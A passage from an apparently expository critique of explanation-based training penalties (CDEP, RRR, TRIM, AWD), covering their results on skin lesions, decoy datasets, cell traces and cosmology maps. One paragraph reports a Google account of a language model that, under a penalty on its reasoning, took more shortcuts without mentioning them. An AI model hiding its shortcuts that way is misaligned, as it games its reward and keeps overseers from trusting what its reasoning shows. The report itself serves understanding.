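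The results below are for test images without patches. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one. F1 combines the share of cancers the network detects with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

| Source | Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter | Plain | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Chapter | CDEP | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| October 2020 revision of the CDEP paper | Plain | 0.87 | 0.56 |
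| October 2020 revision of the CDEP paper | Plain, without the patch images | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| October 2020 revision of the CDEP paper | CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 |

The chapter reports clearly higher scores than the 2020 paper for both plain training and CDEP. It cites that paper for the method but doesn't explain the difference. CDEP's gain over plain training is nearly the same in both sources, at 0.02 in AUC and 0.05 or 0.06 in F1.

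More importantly, the chapter omits a simple baseline. Dropping the patch images from the training set gave an F1 of 0.59, achieving more than half of CDEP's improvement without using any explanations. Someone with this dataset could reasonably choose that simpler fix. It wouldn't work for ColorMNIST, where every training image contains the spurious feature, so CDEP may still be worth using when there is no clean data.

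Rieger and colleagues also noticed rulers in the images. In a rough count, 13% of the cancerous images and 5% of the benign ones contained some sort of measure, probably because doctors like to record the size of a lesion they have diagnosed as cancerous. The networks trained with and without CDEP both learned to use the rulers. The penalty covered only the patches, so the experiment could correct only the fault already found.

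### Independent tests

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods for correcting a model through its explanations. On DecoyMNIST, CDEP raised accuracy from 78.9% to 97.1%, close to the 98.8% that a network reached on images without decoys. On DecoyFMNIST, which uses pictures of clothing, CDEP raised accuracy from 58.3% to 76.7%, while RRR, another of the six methods, reached 89.4%, about the same as a network reached on images without decoys.

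They then gave the methods arbitrary masks, each marking a small rectangle near the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the decoy and the digit or garment. These masks contain no useful information, so they should not affect accuracy. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | CDEP, correct mask | CDEP, arbitrary mask | RRR, correct mask | RRR, arbitrary mask |
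|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST | +18.2 | +17.8 | +19.9 | +3.3 |
| DecoyFMNIST | +18.4 | +12.2 | +31.1 | +1.4 |

With CDEP, the arbitrary mask worked almost as well as the correct one on digits and about two thirds as well on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP fails this sanity check and call its use "worrisome". The networks did improve, but most of the improvement can't have come from the user's information about the decoy. A CD penalty may restrain the network in some general way that happens to help on these datasets, but the experiment doesn't identify the reason.

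This also weakens the ColorMNIST result. Rieger and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased λ, and concluded that CDEP had captured the bias towards colour. But accuracy could also have risen because the penalty helps in general. To rule that out, they would have needed a control that penalised something irrelevant.

In another test, Friedrich and colleagues trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data, until the networks relied heavily on the decoys, and then switched on the penalties. Four methods recovered the lost accuracy, but CDEP and one other did not. This is a drawback because people usually discover a fault by inspecting a trained network, which they might then have to retrain from scratch to use CDEP.

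None of the six methods improved accuracy on skin images without patches. Plain training scored 88.4% and CDEP 87.9%. Friedrich and colleagues also found signs of other spurious features in the images, including dark corners, which became visible in the heat maps of a network trained with RRR to ignore the patches.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, used a stricter measure, the accuracy on whichever group of images the network handled worst. They did this because about 89% of their skin images were benign, so a network could get a high overall accuracy by labelling every image benign. The skin-image groups were cancerous lesions, benign lesions with a patch and benign lesions without one. They also used a new decoy dataset and photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, in which the background is the spurious feature.

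| Worst-group accuracy | Plain | CDEP | Gradient penalty (RRR) | Perturbation and gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits | 10.5% | 10.0% | 46.2% | 95.8% |
| Leaves | 54.8% | 54.2% | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Skin images | 55.9% | 60.9% | 60.2% | 67.5% |

CDEP helped only on the skin images, and even there the results were mixed. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose from 55.9% to 72.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 62.2%. A network that had become more likely to label any lesion benign would show the same pattern, whether or not it still used the patches. In a screening tool, the harm from missing more cancers could easily outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

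Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their set-ups differed from the original ones. Their decoy filled half of the image and randomly swapped places with the digit, which makes it harder to ignore than a small patch in a corner. They think this probably explains the discrepancy on that dataset. For the skin images, they used a small network and measured accuracy, whereas Rieger and colleagues used VGG, a larger network already trained on ImageNet, and measured F1. They suggest that these differences may explain why CDEP did worse than expected. The results suggest that CDEP's benefits depend heavily on the network and the form of the spurious feature, but they don't refute the 2020 experiments.

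### Whether the network changes or only its scores

Training can reduce the explanation error by making the network stop using the marked feature, or by making it keep using the feature in a way that the explanation method doesn't detect.

CD's ReLU rule allows the second possibility. In the hidden unit used earlier to illustrate CD, the second input lowered the output but had a score of 0. Suppose this input indicates a coloured patch and the unit detects signs of cancer. The patch makes a cancer prediction less likely, which is the fault to be corrected, but its score already equals the target, so the penalty has no effect. A real network has many units, and a patch would often get a nonzero score through some of them, but a CD score of zero still does not prove that the network ignores a feature.

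Friedrich and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch by checking each network with several explanation methods, including some not used in its training. They measured how much of the spurious region each method highlighted. With input gradients, which RRR penalizes, RRR reduced the figure to zero on both decoy datasets. With LIME, the figure fell from about 60% to 32% on the digits and from about 58% to 27% on the clothing. RRR had therefore changed more than the networks' gradients, but the correction looked complete only with input gradients and not with LIME.

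Grad-CAM and LIME gave conflicting results for CDEP on the skin images. Under Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network, the highlighted share of the patches fell from 35% to 5%. Under LIME, it rose slightly, from 64% to 67%. Accuracy on unpatched images did not improve, so it is hard to say whether the network had stopped relying on the patches.

Heo and colleagues raise the more general problem that a network penalized at its training examples may behave differently between them. They trained a small network on points with two coordinates, only one of which should have mattered, and penalized its gradient with respect to the other. The decision boundary ignored the irrelevant coordinate near every training point but curved in between, where the coordinate still affected predictions. Smoothing the whole network more strongly fixed this but risked weakening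 its response to relevant features too. Their main proof covers gradient penalties in a particular family of smooth functions, so it doesn't directly apply to CDEP, but the basic concern does.

Their alternative is to change the marked region during training and require the network to keep predicting correctly. This constrains the predictions directly, without relying on an explanation method to identify what the network uses. It works less well when the irrelevant region is large, because there are too many possible changes to search. On the decoy digits, combining it with a gradient penalty worked much better than either method alone.

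Penalties on explanations can produce real improvements. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a classifier that minimizes the relevance of an image's background, as measured by layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit for a prediction back through the layers. The original version of this classifier was more accurate than a pipeline that separated the foreground and then classified it. Higher accuracy is better evidence of improvement than a cleaner heat map, because training on heat maps tends to make them cleaner anyway.

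Some tests for reliance on a feature don't use attributions. Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, tested for statistical dependence between a feature and a classifier's output. By this test, two leading skin-lesion classifiers used the coloured patches, as well as the patient's age and skin colour. A test like this would be informative if applied to a network before and after CDEP, because the penalty doesn't train the network to pass it.

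A related problem has appeared in language models, though it concerned written reasoning and not attributions. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google reported that shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

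## From pixels to frequencies and wavelets with TRIM and AWD, 2020 to 2021

CD and CDEP score parts of the input as the network receives it, such as words or patches of pixels. Those are the wrong units for some scientific data. Cosmologists, for example, map the mass between us and distant galaxies. They infer the map from weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of the galaxies' images as the mass bends their light. A single pixel of such a map means very little, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the clumps of matter fall in different places in every map.

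Cosmologists usually summarize a map by its power spectrum, which measures how much the map varies at each frequency. Low frequencies correspond to broad structures and high frequencies to fine detail. In *Transformation Importance with Applications to Cosmology*, Singh, Ha and colleagues (2020) wanted to attribute a neural network's predictions to these frequencies. They also worried that such networks, which are trained on simulated universes, might learn numerical artifacts of the simulation instead of physics.

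### How TRIM works

Transformation importance (TRIM) converts the input *x* into a more meaningful form *s* = *T*(*x*), such as its frequencies. The trained network *f* accepts only the original form, so TRIM puts the inverse transform in front of it. The combined function takes frequencies, turns them back into an image and passes the image to the network. An ordinary attribution method can then score the frequencies:

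TRIM(*s*) = attr(*f*′; *s*), where *f*′ = *f* ∘ *T*⁻¹ and *s* = *M* ⊙ *T*(*x*)

The mask *M* is 1 for the frequencies someone wants to score and 0 for the others.

Suppose a network subtracts one pixel's value from its neighbour's, and the values are 5 and 4. The output is 1, but a pixel attribution gives scores of +5 and −4, as if both pixels mattered a great deal. The same pixels can be described by their average, 4.5, and half their difference, 0.5. Only the difference contributes to the output, so scores for these two quantities describe what the network does much better than the pixel scores.

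Some transforms lose information. A list of topics, for instance, usually can't reproduce every word count in a document. In such cases, TRIM adds back what was lost so that the network still receives the original input. Singh and colleagues used topics to interpret a fake-news classifier with 94.8% accuracy, and the topic that contributed most to "fake" predictions included the words "clinton" and "emails".

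They also ran a simulation with a known answer. Each dataset consisted of random noise, and the label depended on whether one randomly chosen frequency was above its median. They trained a small network on the labels and checked whether each attribution method gave that frequency the highest score.

| Attribution method used with TRIM | Error | Mistakes in 500 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.4% | 2 |
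| DeepLift | 3.6% | 18 |
| SHAP | 4.0% | 20 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.2% | 21 |

CD's lead is too large to be luck, though every method was right at least 95% of the time. As Singh and colleagues acknowledge, the Fourier transform is exactly invertible, so this is a test of CD, not TRIM. The test was also easy, because a single frequency determined the label, which left no interactions to find, and the inputs were independent, whereas TRIM is used because real pixels are correlated.

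### The scales a cosmology network uses

For the cosmology experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a network to predict Ωₘ, the density of matter in the universe, from simulated lensing maps. The maps came from ten simulated universes with different parameters, with 10,000 maps from each. On 10,000 test maps, the network's predictions explained 92% of the variation in Ωₘ (R² = 0.92).

TRIM with CD gave the highest scores to frequencies around ℓ = 10,000. ℓ measures how finely a pattern divides the sky, and at 10,000 a pattern repeats about every 2.2 arcminutes. Singh and colleagues argue that it makes sense for the network to rely on this range. At much lower frequencies, each map contains only a few large structures, so their strength varies by chance from map to map. At much higher frequencies, the simulation's limited resolution removes detail. The scores near ℓ = 10,000 also grew as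 Ωₘ increased. Structures of this size seem to correspond to galaxy clusters, which are known to be very sensitive to the density of matter.

The argument depends on the simulation being reliable at ℓ = 10,000, which is doubtful. *MassiveNuS* (2017), which introduced these simulations, reports that they have too little power at high ℓ because of limited resolution, and that the shortfall is worse when the source galaxies are closer. Singh and colleagues used the closest set of galaxies available. *Accurate Analytic Model for the Weak Lensing Convergence One-Point Probability Distribution Function* (2020) found that the shortfall begins at around ℓ = 1,000, a tenth of the ℓ at which the TRIM scores peak. Jia Liu, who later co-authored the TRIM paper, and Madhavacheril analysed the same simulations only up to ℓ = 5,000 in *Constraining neutrino mass with tomographic weak lensing one-point probability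 distribution function* (2018).

However, Liu and Madhavacheril describe the simulations as accurate down to a physical scale that corresponds to an ℓ slightly above 10,000 for matter about halfway to the source galaxies. A frequency with too little power can also still be useful if the remaining power varies with Ωₘ. But the peak is near the limits of both the simulations and the images. Singh and colleagues had reduced the maps to pixels 0.8 arcminutes wide, so a pattern at ℓ = 10,000 repeats in less than three pixels.

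TRIM identifies which frequencies a network uses, but it can't determine whether the signal at those frequencies is physical. A direct test would be to run the network on maps from a higher-resolution simulation and see whether its predictions change.

The test maps are a weak check as well. *MassiveNuS* contains one simulated box per universe, and its makers made many maps from each box by randomly shifting and rotating its contents. *Probing Cosmology through Higher-Order CMB Lensing Statistics* (2026) calls such maps "pseudo-independent". Earlier work found them statistically independent enough for many purposes, but an R² measured on the same ten universes is little evidence of accuracy on other universes.

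### From frequencies to wavelets

A frequency describes how quickly a signal varies, while wavelets also describe where. A wavelet is a short wiggle that dies away on either side. To analyse a signal, we slide the wavelet along it and record how well the two match at each position, then stretch the wavelet to twice its width and repeat. Each recorded value is a wavelet coefficient. A large coefficient means the signal changes at that position, suddenly if the wavelet is narrow and gradually if it is wide.

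Taking the average and difference of two pixels, as in the earlier example, is the simplest wavelet transform, apart from a scaling factor. In general, a wavelet transform uses a lowpass filter *h* to smooth the signal and a highpass filter *g* to pick out the differences. Applying both filters again to the smoothed signal gives the coefficients for the next scale. Mathematicians have designed many standard wavelets. One of them, Daubechies 5 (DB5), is defined by a lowpass filter of ten numbers.

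Yu, in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks towards Trustworthiness*, a talk, explained that using CD on the cosmology problem led the group to develop adaptive wavelet distillation (AWD). Distillation means training a simpler model with the help of a complicated one. AWD starts from a standard wavelet and adjusts it until a trained network's behaviour depends on as few coefficients as possible. Ha, Singh and colleagues, in *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, choose *h* and *g* to minimize the sum of three losses:

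reconstruction loss + wavelet loss + γ · Σ |TRIM score of each coefficient|

The reconstruction loss measures how far the signal rebuilt from the coefficients is from the original. It prevents the transform from discarding information.

The wavelet loss keeps the filters mathematically valid. Among other conditions, the numbers in *h* must sum to √2, their squares must sum to 1, and the numbers in *g* must sum to zero. Without these conditions, training could produce an arbitrary pair of filters with none of the properties that make wavelets easy to interpret. The loss also includes a penalty, with strength λ, that favours describing each signal with a few large coefficients.

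The interpretation loss, which is the new part, penalizes the total size of the attributions. This pushes most of them towards zero and leaves a few coefficients to account for the network's predictions. Without this loss, the wavelet would adapt to the signals but not to the outcome that the network predicts. The other two losses are also needed, because they prevent the coefficients from all being multiplied by a large number, which would shrink the gradients without explaining anything. If γ is too large, the filters may stop being a valid wavelet.

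Ha and colleagues mainly computed the attributions in AWD with saliency, the gradient of the network's output with respect to each coefficient, and left more complex methods to future work. They didn't use CD scores, so the evidence for CD doesn't carry over to AWD. A gradient can be close to zero even when the coefficient has contributed a lot.

### Recovering a known wavelet

Ha and colleagues first tested AWD on simulated data. They generated random signals, calculated a response from a few DB5 coefficients at one scale, added a little noise, and trained a network to predict the response. Then they started AWD from a noisy version of DB5 and from two standard wavelets, Symlet 5 and Coiflet 2. AWD moved all three considerably closer to DB5. The results from the noisy DB5 and Coiflet 2 were almost indistinguishable from DB5, although Coiflet 2 uses twelve numbers instead of ten.

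However, Ha and colleagues chose λ and γ to minimize the distance between the learned wavelet and the true one. Someone with real data doesn't know the true wavelet, so couldn't choose the settings this way. Predictive accuracy wouldn't necessarily identify it either, because many other representations of these signals predict the response equally well, as Ha and colleagues point out. The simulation shows that AWD can find the right wavelet under some settings, but not that a user would find those settings.

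Ha and colleagues warn that predictions can be unstable when AWD starts from random numbers, and recommend starting from a known wavelet.

### Predicting whether a cell has taken something in

On real data, they chose the settings by predictive performance, as a user can. The first problem concerns clathrin-mediated endocytosis, the main way cells bring in material from outside. Clathrin molecules gather on the inside of the cell membrane and form a coated pit. If the pit succeeds, it pinches off into the cell, and another protein, auxilin, arrives to help take the coat apart. Many attempts fail, and biologists would like to tell from the clathrin alone which ones succeed.

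The data were fluorescence traces of 40 values each, taken from videos of cells and split at random into 2,936 events for training and 1,005 for testing. The models had to predict the average strength of the auxilin signal, which indicates success. Ha and colleagues trained an LSTM on this task. In the chapter, Singh and colleagues report that biologists examined CD scores for such a network and confirmed that it used reasonable features, including the trace's peak and length.

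AWD then replaced the LSTM with a much simpler linear model, which took as input the six largest wavelet coefficients at each of five scales, 30 numbers in all. Because AWD picks the coefficients by size, it doesn't matter when in the trace an event happens.

| | R² | Compression factor | Computation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB5, a standard wavelet | 0.197 | 0.704 | 0.0002 s |
| LSTM | 0.237 | – | 0.0449 s |
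| AWD without the interpretation loss | 0.231 | 0.651 | 0.0002 s |
| AWD | 0.262 | 0.574 | 0.0002 s |

AWD's R² is about 10% higher than the LSTM's. The compression factor is the share of coefficients whose size and attribution are both non-negligible, so a lower figure means fewer coefficients matter. AWD and the standard wavelet are both more than 200 times faster than the LSTM, so the speed comes from using a small linear model rather than from distillation.

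Without the interpretation loss, AWD adapts its wavelet to the signals but gets no information from the LSTM. Its R² of 0.231 is already close to the LSTM's, and adding the interpretation loss raises it to 0.262. Roughly half of the total improvement over DB5 therefore comes from adapting the wavelet and half from the network's attributions. This is good evidence that the attributions contain information useful for prediction, and more convincing than the comparison with DB5 alone.

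The margins are small, though. The published uncertainty for AWD, 0.001, covers only differences between random seeds. With 1,005 events and an R² of about 0.25, the choice of events alone gives a standard error of roughly 0.02. Comparing two models on the same events is more precise, but the 0.025 gap between AWD and the LSTM could still be partly due to chance. All the models are also weak predictors. Even AWD leaves about three quarters of the variation in the auxilin signal unexplained, so it would often be wrong about a single event.

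Biologists can look at the learned wavelet directly. Ha and colleagues interpret it as a detector for a large build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists already knew about how a coated pit grows and then rapidly comes apart. Some of this match is built in, because any valid wavelet must average to zero and so always contrasts a high stretch with a low one. Ha and colleagues also found that a reasonable range of settings gave wavelets that detect edges. The more specific pattern of a large rise and an abrupt fall is better evidence, but they illustrated it with the best wavelet from one run.

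### Counting peaks in the lensing maps

Ha and colleagues returned to the cosmology problem with the same kind of network and simulations. Cosmologists already had a simple method for estimating Ωₘ. They pass a small filter over a map, count the peaks of various heights, and predict Ωₘ from the counts. Ha and colleagues kept this method but used filters from AWD. The error below is the root mean square error in Ωₘ, multiplied by 100.

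| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Peak counting with DB5 | 1.569 |
| Peak counting with a Laplace filter | 1.369 |
| Peak counting with AWD, no interpretation loss | 1.354 |
| Peak counting with a Roberts cross filter | 1.259 |
| Neural network | 1.156 |
| Peak counting with AWD | 1.029 |

In *Distilling neural networks into wavelet models using interpretations*, Ha, Singh and Yu (2021) called it surprising that AWD's error was 11% lower than the network's. The comparison with the control, which omits the interpretation loss, is again more important. The control's learned filter did worse than the Roberts cross, an old edge detector that involves no learning. Adding the loss cut the error by 24%, a clearer gain than in the endocytosis data. The compression factor was nearly the same for AWD (0.610) and DB5 (0.620).

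Peak counting has an advantage over the neural network in this comparison. According to the appendix of the preprint version, *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021), peak counting picks the known universe that best matches the map's counts. It can therefore get Ωₘ exactly right, while the network has to estimate the value without a list to choose from. The advantage would disappear on real observations, where the true value may not be on any list. The other filters, including the control, went through the same step, so the comparisons among filters are fair.

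The learned filters are symmetric and resemble the "matched filters" that cosmologists have used to find peaks. Ha and colleagues note that this agrees with physical theory, in which peaks in the maps carry much of the information. But they had chosen a peak-counting model in advance, so the distilled model could hardly have relied on anything else. They also cut the 12 × 12 filters down to the 3 × 3 blocks that held most of the weight, but the conditions for a valid wavelet apply only to the full filters.

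The original network may have relied on something different. In *Interpreting deep learning models for weak lensing*, Zorrilla Matilla, Sharma and colleagues (2020) studied a similar network trained on other simulated maps. They first applied the weight-randomization test described earlier. Only two interpretation methods passed, and one was the plain gradient that AWD uses. Deep Taylor decomposition, for example, failed because it produced nearly the same heat map for a random network as for the trained one.

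With the two methods that passed, 83% to 86% of the attribution on noiseless maps fell on regions with less matter than average, not on peaks. When Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues retrained the network on maps with realistic noise, the share in those sparse regions fell to between 2% and 13%, and the highest peaks became much more important. The *MassiveNuS* maps contain no observational noise, so a network trained on them as supplied might well use the emptier regions. The two studies used different networks and maps, so this doesn't refute AWD, but it suggests that a filter can be excellent for counting peaks without describing most of what the network learned.

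Physicists can also sometimes calculate what a wavelet should measure in cosmological data, which provides a stronger check than resemblance to a familiar filter. *Theoretical wavelet ℓ₁-norm from one-point PDF prediction* (2024) derives from theory how the distribution of wavelet coefficients should change with the density of matter, and its predictions agree well with the *MassiveNuS* simulations. However, the comparison used a filter with an inner radius of 22.5 arcminutes, which is far coarser than AWD's three-pixel filters.
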